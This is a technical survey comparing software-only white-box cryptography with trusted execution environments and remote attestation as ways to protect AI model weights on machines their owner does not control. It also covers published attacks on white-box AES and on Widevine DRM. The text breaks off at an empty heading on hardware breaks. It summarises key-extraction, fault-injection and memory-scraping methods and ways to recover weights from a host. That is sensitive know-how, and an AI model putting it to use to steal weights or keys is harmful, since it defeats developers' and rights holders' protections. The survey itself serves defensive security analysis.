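# Protecting AI model weights on untrusted machines: software-only white-box methods compared with trusted hardware and remote attestation

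## Running a model on a machine its owner does not trust

A trained neural network consists of a program, which is usually short and often public, and a very large set of numbers called weights, which hold the results of training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. Training and fine-tuning a large language model costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A developer that answers requests from its own servers can keep the weights to itself, but many models run inside phone apps, on the servers of a hospital that does not want patient records to leave the building, or on machines rented from a cloud company. The developer then has to put the weights on a machine that somebody else controls, and wants to keep that person from copying them or using the model beyond the agreed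 terms.

A model's owner can try to protect it on an untrusted machine in two main ways. Software-only protection rewrites the program so that its secrets are hard to find, and it works on any machine. Hardware protection relies on processors that isolate a computation from everything else on the machine and can prove to a remote party which program they are running. Software-only methods developed around pay television and copy-protected media. The hardware methods come from phones and cloud computing, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using them to protect model weights from theft.

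### Parties, assets and attackers

The developer trains the model and owns the weights. The deployer builds a product or service on the model. The host is the machine that runs the model, together with whoever controls that machine. One firm can fill two of these three roles. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own building is both deployer and host, but if it rents a cloud machine, the cloud company becomes the host. With a phone app, the app's maker is the deployer and each customer's phone is the host. The parties may also keep secrets from one another. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) covers a case in which the client and the model's owner hold different secrets and a third party's cloud does the computing, so the client and the owner must each approve the cloud machine separately.

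The developer may want to protect a decryption key, the weights themselves, or limits on how often the model may run, for whom and until when. Attackers usually have similar targets in commercial software. According to the *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019), they try to steal keys or intellectual property and to break licence checks and copy protection.

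Protections for the key, the weights and the limit on use can fail separately. A host that obtains the key can decrypt the weights, and a host that has the weights can run them without limit. But the weights can be readable in memory even if the key stays hidden. Even if both stay hidden, the host can run the model a million times on a licence for a thousand, for example by a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the program and so resets its run counter. A customer can also build an imitation of the model from its answers alone, without obtaining the key or the weights or exceeding the limit.

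How hard each asset is to protect depends on who is attacking.

The device user holds a phone or computer and controls all the software on it. Researchers in software protection call this user a "man-at-the-end" attacker. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2023) lists the tools such an attacker can use, including emulators, debuggers, disassemblers and custom operating systems. These tools let the user read, change, copy and rerun everything a program does on the host, which makes the user a white-box attacker.

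**The host administrator** runs a server and controls its firmware (the code that starts the machine) and its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones). The administrator may be the cloud company or one dishonest employee. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes how an administrator can modify a customer's software before it starts on an ordinary virtual machine, and read or write its memory while it runs. The administrator is therefore also a white-box attacker against unprotected software.

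**The physical attacker** can open the machine and access the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, without having to change the machine's software. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scattering weights around a GPU's memory, gives the example of an attacker who could reconstruct the model's parameters from traffic captured by a snooping device on the link between a server and its accelerator.

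The same attacker often has these powers together. A server's owner is normally also its administrator, and a phone's user can also take the phone apart. MITRE (2026) observes in a draft threat model that attackers of embedded devices often have physical access. The distinction is still useful because running a debugger is far easier than tapping a memory bus, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

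### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

Engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (during processing). Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A developer can encrypt the weights file with a standard cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), and nobody without the key can read the weights from the disk or the download, but the weights are harder to protect while the model is running.

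Most of the work in a neural network is multiplication of inputs by weights. If a layer has a matrix of weights $W$ and receives a list of numbers $x$, it computes

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

for every output $i$. The multiplier in the processor needs the number $W_{ij}$. An AES ciphertext of $W_{ij}$ is useless to it, because AES scrambles bits without preserving any arithmetic relation between them. So at some point between the disk and the multiplier, something has to decrypt the weights.

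Homomorphic encryption is an exception because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so in principle a host could run a model whose weights it never sees. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times in speed and size, and conclude that it is impractical for language models. It also doesn't assure the developer that the host performed the right computation.

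Weights can be usable without being the original ones. A program could store each row of $W$ multiplied by a secret number and divide the result by that number afterwards, so that the host would find only disguised weights in memory. But if the division also runs on the host, the host can copy it along with the disguised weights and run both on another machine, which gives it a working model without learning $W$. Copying a whole protected program instead of extracting its secret is called code lifting. A disguise can prevent code lifting only if some necessary part of the computation stays where the host cannot copy it. Even then, a host that can choose the inputs to a single hidden layer and read its raw outputs can recover $W$ one column at a time by setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0.

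The scale of the exposure depends on the model's size, which is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A dense model uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the processor must fetch all of them from memory for each token it generates. Memory bandwidth divided by model size therefore gives an upper limit on speed for a single user. The figures below come from Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

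| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2 | 140 GB | 4.8 TB/s (Nvidia H200 GPU) | 34 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.5 | 35 GB | 4.8 TB/s (Nvidia H200 GPU) | 137 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.5 | 4 GB | 0.077 TB/s (flagship phone) | 19 |

At 34 tokens per second, all 140 GB cross from memory to processor about every 29 milliseconds. Little else does. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) estimates that weights make up 90 to 99 percent of memory traffic in typical use, and that the other data for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model comes to less than 1.4 GB. Actual speeds are lower than the ceiling, and a server can spread one reading of the weights over many users at once. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, an online guide, gives the general form for small batches:

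$$\text{time per step} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{users} \times \text{cache per user} + \text{size of weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

where the cache holds intermediate results for the text so far. The weights appear in the formula once however many users there are, and they never drop out of it. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, read fewer weights per token but still have to keep all of them in memory.

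The weights are also easy to find. According to *CloakLM*, common serving software places them in large contiguous regions of memory, leaves them there and reads them in a predictable order. An AES key is much easier to hide, because it is only 16 bytes and the program needs it only while decrypting. Its size also makes it much easier to smuggle out than the 140 GB weight file. But size alone gives the weights little protection, since a network link of 10 gigabits per second can carry 140 GB in under two minutes.

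### Hiding secrets in software

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but is harder to understand. White-box cryptography applies this idea to a cipher, building the key into the software in a form meant to hide it from a white-box attacker. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) set out the problem for AES and proposed spreading the key across a network of lookup tables. They assumed that hostile software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the cipher, and can watch it run with the real key and see and alter every internal detail. An ordinary implementation of AES has no security under these conditions, because the key is in memory when it is used.

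An attacker in this position hardly needs the key, because they could simply let the program decrypt whatever they want. Chow and colleagues accepted this. They were concerned with films, music and books on the internet, where a customer who misuses one machine does modest damage but a customer who publishes a key can defeat the protection for everybody. This reasoning applies poorly to model weights. Losing one film matters little to a studio, but a device user who lets the protected program decrypt the weights once and saves them from memory has the entire asset, because white-box cryptography protects the key and not the decrypted weights. A developer could not easily run the model itself in this style either, because the method is far slower and takes up far more space than ordinary encryption. Chow and colleagues recommended it for small tasks such as unlocking other keys.

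They also suggested replacing the software regularly, so that each version has to resist attack for only a limited time. That makes sense for a key that the developer can change, but stolen weights keep working after any update.

A limit on use is even weaker when only software enforces it, because a white-box attacker can remove the program's usage check or reset the counter that the check reads.

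Obfuscation may only delay an attacker. Theory rules out a general method that would hide everything about every program except its inputs and outputs. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that result but said it might not apply to the programs they cared about. They aimed at practical protection and conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists. De Sutter and colleagues likewise say that an attacker with enough time will always defeat software protection, so the defender's goal is to make the attack cost more than it earns. Whether a given product achieves this is difficult to judge. Of the 571 papers on obfuscation and program analysis that De Sutter and colleagues examined, only seven both proposed a new technique and tested what an attacker might do in response.

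### Isolating the computation in hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data out of reach of the host's software. The industry calls protecting data in use this way "confidential computing". The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing its data, altering its data, or altering its code.

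A TEE protects the weights mainly through isolation and memory encryption. Isolation stops other programs, including the hypervisor, from reading the TEE's memory. Memory encryption protects data that leaves the processor. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory chips, computes on it unencrypted, and encrypts the results before sending them back, using a key that no software on the host can read. The weights must still exist in usable form, but only inside the chip. A confidential virtual machine extends this protection to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a deployer can move existing software into it with little or no change. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

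A remote developer cannot inspect the host's machine, so the host could claim to have a trusted execution environment (TEE) while running the model on an ordinary machine. Remote attestation is meant to let the developer check this claim. When the host loads a program into the TEE, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings. The developer sends a random number as a challenge, and the hardware returns a report containing the measurement and the challenge, signed with an attestation key that the host cannot read. The developer then checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the challenge is the one just sent (otherwise the host could replay an old report), and that the measurement matches the expected program.

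The key to the weights leaves the developer's side only after these checks pass, usually from a key broker, the server that runs them. The key has to come after the checks because the program reaches the host unencrypted, as ANSSI explains, and the administrator could read any key packed inside it from the start.

The developer learns fairly little from a valid attestation report. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation proves which code is running but does not prove that the code is good. A program with the correct measurement will pass even if it has a flaw that leaks the weights. The measurement also covers only what the host loaded at the start, so that initial code has to check whatever it loads later. The host cannot edit a usage counter inside a TEE, but the count has to survive a restart, so it is stored on a disk the host supplies. Xie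 and colleagues list rollback to an older valid state among the threats a TEE program must defend against.

Running a model in trusted hardware slows it modestly. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models inside Intel TEEs and measured a throughput loss of under 10 percent on a single processor, but 12 to 24 percent for TDX when the model was spread over two. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, which has its own confidential mode, the loss was 4 to 8 percent.

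Availability is a bigger obstacle, at least on consumer devices. *Amulet* (2025) describes a phone or PC that downloads an encrypted model and receives the key directly into its TEE after attestation. But ANSSI points out that manufacturers now restrict confidential computing to their server processors, and that TrustZone, Arm's TEE technology, does not by itself provide remote attestation of the code it runs. A developer is therefore most likely to have to fall back on software when the attacker is the device's user.

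On servers, TEEs are designed to stop an attacker who administers the host. Industry documents differ on whether they should also stop physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium counted bus monitoring among the attacks that confidential computing should address, and excluded only more invasive ones such as scraping chips. Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is more cautious and concedes that confidential computing depends on the physical security of the data centre. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. The vendors' position matters most to a developer, because vendors design the memory encryption and decide what to fix. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that the attestation report contains no information about who operates the machine, so a developer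 cannot use attestation to check whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage.

ANSSI goes further and judges confidential computing insufficient even against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises users concerned about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or run their own hardware. This is sensible advice for a bank that rents a server, but a developer whose customer insists on running the model in-house would have to decline the sale to follow it.

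## White-box AES: hiding a key in software

To keep the AES key out of memory, Chow and colleagues designed a program generator. It takes an AES key and a source of random numbers and produces a program that performs AES under that one key, almost entirely by looking up values in precomputed tables. The contents of the tables depend on the key, but the key itself is not stored anywhere.

### Turning AES into tables

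AES processes data in blocks of 16 bytes. With a 128-bit key, it puts each block through ten rounds, most of which have four steps. One step XORs each byte with a byte of the round key, which AES derives from the main key. XOR (written ⊕) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Another step replaces each byte using a fixed public table, the S-box. The other two steps are ShiftRows, which moves the bytes around, and MixColumns, which blends them in groups of four.

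Chow and colleagues first merged the key with the S-box. For a key byte $k$, the generator computes

$$T(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

for all 256 values of $x$. It makes one such table for every byte of every round, or 160 in all. On its own this gives no protection. The S-box is public, so anybody can take one entry of the table, find the S-box input that produces it, and work back to $k$.

The protection comes from random encodings. An encoding is a secret, randomly chosen reshuffling of the values that pass from one table to the next. The generator applies it to the output of the first table and builds its reversal into the second. If $X$ and $Y$ are two consecutive steps and $F$, $G$ and $H$ are encodings, the program stores only

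$$X' = G \circ X \circ F^{-1} \quad\text{and}\quad Y' = H \circ Y \circ G^{-1},$$

where the rightmost operation comes first. Running one after the other gives $H \circ (Y \circ X) \circ F^{-1}$. The encoding $G$ has cancelled out, and the unencoded value between the two steps has never been in memory.

In a toy version with the numbers 0 to 3, the first table contains the key 2, the second contains the key 1, and $g$ is the secret encoding between them.

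| Input | S-box | First table, key 2 | Encoding $g$ | First table as stored | Second table, key 1 | Second table as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For input 3, the unencoded tables give 3 and then 0. The stored tables give 2 and then 0, so the intermediate value is disguised but the final answer is correct. An attacker can't learn anything about the first table's key from that stored table alone, because for each of the four possible keys, some encoding would produce the entries 3, 0, 1, 2. But if the attacker runs every input through both stored tables in sequence, $g$ cancels out and the outputs are 3, 2, 1, 0. Only four of the sixteen possible key pairs give those outputs.

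In the real cipher, the size of the tables forces compromises. A single table for all of AES under one key would expose only inputs and outputs, but Chow and colleagues calculated that it would take about $5.4 \times 10^{39}$ bytes. Even MixColumns, which works on four bytes at once, is too wide for a practical table. They therefore cut it into strips that each take one byte, and added up the results with small XOR tables that take four bits from each of two earlier results. This limits every encoding to four bits, so it reshuffles just sixteen values. To compensate, they inserted further secret transformations, called mixing bijections, that spread each bit's influence over several tables. The implementation needs additional tables to undo them.

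The very first input and the very last output would still be bare. Chow and colleagues covered them with external encodings, which some other part of the application, or a server, has to apply beforehand and remove afterwards. If $E_K$ is AES under the key $K$, the program actually computes

$$E'_K = G \circ E_K \circ F^{-1},$$

where $F$ and $G$ are now the external encodings. This is no longer AES under any key, and someone who copies only this part of the application cannot use it on ordinary AES data.

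The tables take 770,048 bytes in total, and each block requires 3,104 lookups. A fast conventional implementation has 4,352 bytes of tables and performs about 300 operations per block, so the white-box version needs roughly 177 times the memory and ten times the work.

Chow and colleagues also estimated how hard the tables would be to undo by counting, for each type, the combinations of encodings that could have produced the same table. The weakest type had about $2^{48}$ combinations, which they equated with three days' work for a 1 GHz computer if the attacker could recognise the right one. They knew of no way to recognise it, and thought the margin acceptable for protecting part of a book or a film.

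### Three ways to recover the key

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, found a much faster attack. They agreed that a single table reveals little, so they analysed whole rounds. Inside a round, the encodings between tables cancel, as $g$ does in the toy example, and only those at the round's two edges remain. An attacker can feed chosen values into the round and observe the outputs. Since everything between the edges is ordinary AES apart from the key, the attacker can look for edge encodings that would produce those outputs. Billet and colleagues solved this algebraically, first for the nonlinear part of the encodings and then for the linear part. The encoding at the end of one round is the inverse of the one at the start of the next, so progress on one round also helps with the adjacent rounds.

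An attacker could recover the whole key from three consecutive rounds in fewer than $2^{30}$ steps. That is about one second instead of three days, by the conversion Chow and colleagues used. The external encodings made little difference because the attacker can work on the middle rounds.

Later designers tried dummy rounds, deliberate perturbations and alternative mathematical descriptions of AES. In *WBSLT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found eleven concrete white-box designs for AES and ciphers built like it. Attackers had extracted keys from all eleven. Tang, Gong and colleagues note that two newer types of design, which use large encodings to protect a different family of ciphers, are also insecure against algebraic attack.

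An algebraic attacker must first understand the design. Differential computation analysis, which Bos and colleagues introduced in 2016, mostly removes that requirement. *Exploiting Linearity in White-Box AES* (Klemsa and Novotný) states that the attack requires neither knowledge of the implementation nor reverse engineering.

The idea comes from smartcards, where engineers recover keys by measuring a chip's power consumption. In software, the attacker can record the exact values in memory while running the program on many different inputs. They then guess one byte of the key, calculate a bit that AES would produce internally if the guess were right, and look for places in the records that correlate with that prediction. A correct guess stands out statistically. Because the attacker can guess each byte separately, finding all sixteen takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up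 to $2^{128}$ for the whole key at once. Encodings are meant to hide the correlation, but reshuffling only sixteen values often, though not always, leaves some of it behind. Klemsa and Novotný point out that the basic method succeeded less than 100 percent of the time against the design of Chow and colleagues, and they proposed an extension to improve on it.

Differential fault analysis is the third family of attacks, and it also began with hardware. The attacker introduces a small error into the computation and compares the faulty output with the correct one. If the error changes one byte late in the computation, it spreads to exactly four bytes of the output, and the way those four bytes change depends on the last round key. Quarkslab, a security company, explains that eight well-placed errors are generally enough to determine that round key for AES-128, and that a simple calculation then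 gives the main key. Each fault on a smartcard risks triggering the chip's self-destruct mechanism, but with software the attacker only changes a byte in a copy of the program and can do so thousands of times.

Quarkslab tried this attack on several public white-box programs. It took 5.3 seconds on a laptop to break one that had resisted differential computation analysis because its encodings were eight bits wide. Breaking an open-source version of Chow and colleagues' design took 300 seconds, or about three once the researchers knew which part of the tables to disturb. The attack failed on a program based on a design by Xiao and Lai, although other researchers had already broken that design algebraically.

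Fault analysis requires the attacker to see the output without its external encoding. A developer can leave the output encoded if a server removes the encoding later, but if the application removes it on the same machine, the attacker can read the result at that point.

### The WhibOx contests

Published designs may not represent what companies sell, since many firms keep their methods secret. In WhibOx, a series of public contests, designers don't have to explain their methods either. Each designer hides a key they chose in a program and posts the source code, and anyone may try to extract the key.

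| Edition | Algorithm | Entries | Unbroken at the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| March to August 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | 2 days |
| May to September 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 0 | almost 5 days |

Only 13 of the 94 entries in the 2017 WhibOx contest lasted more than a day. The rules for the second edition allowed a program up to 20 MB of memory and one second per run (WhibOx, 2019), far more than Chow and colleagues had used. Three entries were still unbroken when that contest closed, partly because many designers had submitted just before the deadline. Researchers extracted the three remaining keys within weeks.

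The two most recent editions dealt with ECDSA, a digital signature algorithm, so they are weaker evidence about AES. ECDSA uses a fresh secret number for every signature, and leaking that number gives away the key, so attackers have an additional target. On the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard, IDEMIA's security team won among the designers, and a team mostly from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency won among the attackers with 46 successful breaks. Each team was also runner-up in the other category. The organisers have not announced a later edition and are looking for a host.

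How far the contest results apply to commercial products is debatable. Contest attackers receive readable source code, whereas a vendor would ship a compiled program and add further layers of obfuscation around the cipher, which take time to remove. But the 2024 prizes totaled $2,000, and someone who wants to steal a valuable model has more reason to persist. Attackers have also broken commercial products, including the white-box AES in Google's Widevine video protection.

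Designers continue to propose new schemes. Shi and colleagues trace the earlier failures to the attacker's ability to isolate and study a single round, so their design tries to hide the boundaries between rounds. Each table leaves part of an addition unfinished, and the next table completes it. They calculate that an attacker would have to analyze an indivisible structure of 50 layers, compared with five in the earlier designs they examined. They also add random masks and shuffling to counter the two automated attacks. The tables for AES take up 9.78 MB.

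No break of this design seems to have been published, but it appeared only in February 2026, and the design of Chow and colleagues lasted about two years before it was broken. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a formal security proof for a white-box cipher of this kind. They rely on showing that known attacks fail.

Charlès and Udovenko (2025) seek a more rigorous basis for countermeasures in *Haystack ciphers*. They treat a countermeasure as an encryption scheme and relate standard definitions of secure encryption to resistance against attacks that use recorded traces or injected faults. They judge that no existing countermeasure clearly meets even the minimum requirement, but that available tools could plausibly achieve it. This is more hopeful than the contest results suggest, but it concerns only the automated attacks.

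### Copying the program instead of the key

*On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) argues that even if a design kept its key secret, this alone would provide no useful security in most applications. For example, a program could hide its key perfectly and still return every message unencrypted. The more practical problem is code lifting, in which a customer gives a friend the whole decryption program instead of the key. External encodings hinder this only if the thief copies the cipher without the code around it.

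One defence is **incompressibility**, which makes the program awkward to smuggle out or post online. The designer makes the program very large and ensures that it stops working if any substantial part is missing. Several special-purpose ciphers take this approach, including SPACE, SPNbox and WEM, but none of them is AES. Rodrigues, Dahab and colleagues note in *A Minimal White-Box Dedicated Cipher Proposal Using Incompressible Lookup Tables* that such ciphers take more memory and run more slowly than standard ones. Alpirez Bock and colleagues add that the size also makes legitimate distribution harder, particularly to phones.

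An attacker may not want to move the tables. In *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers*, Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) consider malware that stays on the machine and corrupts some table entries so that messages encrypted later are easier to read. If the malware can choose which entries to change and their new values, and can alter up to a quarter of the table, it can recover a message from SPACE or a similar cipher called Galaxy with a probability of 1 in 256, which is very high by cryptographic standards. WEM was much more resistant to the attack.

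Traceability is meant to identify customers who leak copies of a program, not to prevent copying. Each customer receives a version with a different hidden mark, so a pirated copy can be traced to the person who leaked it. This suits pay television, where the customer is the suspect. It does little for a payment app, because the app's owner does not want to share it and the attacker is usually a third party.

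Alpirez Bock and colleagues prefer to bind the program to one device. In their scheme, the device contains a secret master key and derives from it a subkey, which the designer builds into the program. Before encrypting a message, the program computes a query from the message and sends it to the device. The device returns a response that only it can calculate, and the program continues only if the response is correct. Because the query depends on the message, an eavesdropper who captures a response can use it to encrypt only the message it was issued for. If an attacker extracts the subkey, the designer can derive a new one and replace the program.

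They also considered binding a program to an application, such as one that first asks for a password. They could not find a satisfactory definition of security for this, because a white-box attacker can watch the owner type the password and then use it with a copy.

Device binding works only if the device contains something the attacker cannot read. Shi and colleagues leave it out of their goals because this requirement departs from the aim of protecting a program by software alone.

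### What theory rules out

These designs may have been broken because their designers lacked ingenuity or because of a mathematical limit. Chow and colleagues acknowledged such a limit, which Barak, Goldreich and colleagues had proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). No obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, which is a program whose code reveals nothing that its holder could not learn by submitting inputs and reading outputs.

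The central argument uses two programs. The first, $C$, contains two long random secrets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It returns $\beta$ if its input is exactly $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. The second, $D$, takes another program $P$ as its input, runs it on $\alpha$ and checks the answer:

$$D(P) = 1 \ \text{ if } P(\alpha) = \beta, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Someone who can only query the two programs has practically no chance of guessing $\alpha$. To them, $C$ looks like a program that always returns 0, and they cannot write a program that makes $D$ return 1. Someone who has the obfuscated code of $C$ can pass it to $D$ without understanding it, and $D$ runs it and returns 1. No amount of obfuscation can prevent this, because an obfuscated $C$ must still behave like $C$. The holder of the code has therefore learned something that the outsider could not, and if $D$ returns a secret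 instead of 1, they have learned the secret. The full proof also has to merge $C$ and $D$ into one program, which takes some technical work.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues adapted this idea to encryption. They start with any secure encryption scheme and modify it to check, before encrypting a message, whether the message is a program that encrypts correctly under the scheme's own key. The modified scheme runs the program on a series of test messages and compares the results. If the program passes, the scheme attaches its secret key to the output. Otherwise it encrypts as usual.

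The modified scheme is as secure as the original against an outsider, because nobody without the key can write a program that passes the test. But anyone with a white-box version of the scheme already has such a program, so they can give it its own code as input and read the key from the output. This works however the designer produced the white-box version, as long as it still encrypts correctly.

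The attack fails once the program depends on a device. The program cannot encrypt anything without the device's responses, so it fails the test when given itself as input. Alpirez Bock and colleagues discuss this alongside a 2019 result in which some of them showed that a designer can protect any secure encryption scheme in a device-bound payment application, if the application derives a fresh key for each message. The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker form of obfuscation that is still far too slow to use.

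The two results suggest that hardware makes the problem easier, but together they do not prove it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not complementary. The negative result concerns a scheme with a single fixed key, while the positive one changes the key every time. They present the advantage of device-bound programs as reasoned speculation, and proposed testing it with a contest in which attackers could run each program only a limited number of times. The WhibOx editions since then have covered only key extraction from ordinary programs.

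The negative result rules out a universal method that would protect every secure cipher in plain software, but it leaves open whether someone could find a method for AES in particular. The argument relies on a contrived cipher that reveals its key when given a copy of itself as input. AES does not do this, and its 16-byte input is too short to hold a program anyway. For some specially structured ciphers, theorists can already show how to keep the key from being extracted. The case against white-box AES is therefore empirical and rests on the eleven broken designs and the 121 contest entries whose keys attackers recovered.

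Alpirez Bock and colleagues observe that even a perfect black box would not stop code lifting, because a thief can copy the box without opening it. In this respect, the theory is irrelevant to a developer who wants to protect a model.

### Decrypting weights with a hidden key

A straightforward way to use white-box AES is to encrypt the weights file and ship an application whose built-in decryptor hides the key. Speed is the first difficulty. Shi and colleagues measured encryption with their AES tables at 0.18 to 3.29 MB per second, depending on the machine, and decryption has nearly the same structure. At the highest speed, a 4 GB model for a phone would take about 20 minutes to decrypt, and a 140 GB model nearly 12 hours. At the lowest speed, the phone model would take about six hours.

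The developer would more likely follow the advice of Chow and colleagues and use the white-box program only to decrypt a second key, which ordinary AES then uses to decrypt the file at full speed. But a white-box attacker can copy the second key from memory while ordinary AES is using it, then decrypt the file anywhere without analyzing the white-box tables. The hidden key would still hinder someone who unpacks the application and searches its files for a key without running it.

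The defences against code lifting also lose most of their value, because they were meant for programs that remain useful, and someone who steals a model needs the decryptor only once. Making the decryptor incompressible would be pointless against a thief who is prepared to copy 140 GB of weights and can leave the decryptor behind. A traceable decryptor has the same weakness, since its mark is in the program and not in the decrypted weights. To trace a leak, the developer would have to mark each customer's weights differently.

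Binding the scheme to hardware works in the payment application partly because the attacker is not the phone's owner and can obtain only a few responses from the device. With a model, the attacker may be the host itself, which has the device and permission to use it. Loading a 140 GB model legitimately requires decrypting all 8.75 billion of its AES blocks. Blocking those decryptions would lock out the paying customer too, and once they are done, the weights are in ordinary memory, where the host can read them without the device. The device would protect the weights only if it kept them inside after decryption and did the multiplications there as well, which would make it a trusted execution environment.

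## Widevine video protection in its software and hardware versions

Google's Widevine is a digital rights management (DRM) system, which encrypts films and music and controls who can decrypt them. Netflix, Disney+ and many other streaming services use it on their customers' devices. Some of these devices run Widevine entirely in software, and others keep the sensitive parts in a TEE. Both versions follow nearly the same protocol and face the same attacker, a customer who can do anything to the device and wants a copy to keep or share. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment in what the hardware adds.

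Google defines three security levels, which Custodio (2025), in *Revisiting Widevine L3*, summarises by where each step takes place.

| Level | Where the device decrypts the video | Where it processes the decrypted video |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | TEE | TEE |
| L2 | TEE | Ordinary software |
| L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |

Android phones use L1 if they have a suitable TEE and L3 otherwise. They do not use L2, which protects the keys but not the decrypted video. White-box AES has a similar limitation, since at best it can protect a key but not the decrypted weights.

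### From the root key to the film

Google discloses the full Widevine protocol only under a non-disclosure agreement. Patat, Sabt and Fouque reconstructed it for *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) by reverse-engineering the software of four Android phones. They found that the software and hardware versions use the same chain of keys.

The chain starts with the keybox, a 128-byte record that contains an identifier for the device and a secret AES key called the device key. For L1, the manufacturer installs the keybox in the factory. The L3 software creates its own when it first runs. The device then works through four steps:

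1. It uses keys derived from the device key to obtain an RSA private key from a provisioning server. (RSA is a cipher with separate public and private keys.) It encrypts this key again and stores it, so it normally needs to do this only once.
2. When the customer chooses a film, the device signs a licence request with the RSA key. The licence server replies with a session key that only this RSA key can decrypt.
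3. From the session key, the device derives further keys, and with these it decrypts the content keys that came with the licence.
4. A content key, which is an ordinary 128-bit AES key, decrypts the film.

Each content key comes with a record of how long it is valid and what the device may do with it.

The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the chain. A content key decrypts one film at one resolution, while a device key lets the thief decrypt the keys below it, including every content key the service will send to that device. In PC browsers, the chain starts one step lower, with an RSA key that the software contains in white-box form.

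At L1, these keys and the decrypted film exist in readable form only inside the TEE. L3 performs the same steps in obfuscated code on the ordinary processor.

### Four breaks of the software version

In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3 after "a few evenings of work". According to Android Police, a technology news site, he used publicly available tools and differential fault analysis to recover the key from Widevine's white-box AES in Chrome on Linux. He could then decrypt streams with ordinary media software. Buchanan considered the weakness a design flaw, not a bug. He thought Google could make the attack harder with more obfuscation, but only by slowing the software down. He released no code.

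In October 2020, Tomer Hadad broke an updated version of Widevine's software protection for Chrome on Windows, which hid an RSA key instead of an AES key. He said he used mathematical tricks against the white-box algorithm, but did not say how long the attack took. *WideLeak*, a companion study of streaming apps by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, reports that all Windows devices shared this key. Hadad could therefore put it into a browser extension that worked for anyone who downloaded it.

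KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020) reports that Google said it was updating its code protection. Hadad replied that the flaw was inevitable in software. Google also demanded that GitHub take down copies of the extension. According to the project's page, *Widevine L3 Decryptor*, the extension stopped working on 31 May 2021, about seven months after its release.

Patat, Sabt and Fouque recovered the keybox, including the device key, from the memory of a Nexus 5, a phone from 2013, without having to attack a cipher or break the obfuscation. The phone's L3 software loaded the keybox into memory while using it, then freed that memory without erasing it. Most of the work was learning how Widevine operated, so that they knew what to look for and when. They learned the protocol from L1, the hardware version, because its program inside the TEE was not obfuscated and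 even contained descriptive debugging messages. They then recognised the same steps in L3. Google gave their report its highest priority and issued a patch.

The most recent of the four is *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* by the security company Neodyme. Custodio presented it at the Hack.lu conference in October 2025. It describes several attacks on a 2018 Android version of the software. One repeated the recovery from memory, which Custodio described in the slides as easier than expected. Another used fault analysis to find the key that protected the stored keybox. Fewer than ten faults revealed the first parts of that key, and Neodyme spent most of the project getting the software to run in an emulator. The cipher looked like an ordinary fast implementation inside obfuscated code, although Neodyme had expected white-box AES.

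Neodyme also removed the obfuscation, learned how the software generates keyboxes, and could then make new ones. The software dates from 2018, so this is weak evidence about the current version. But Neodyme judged that publishing its findings would make no practical difference, because web services already provide the decryption keys for L3 films.

### Breaks of the hardware version

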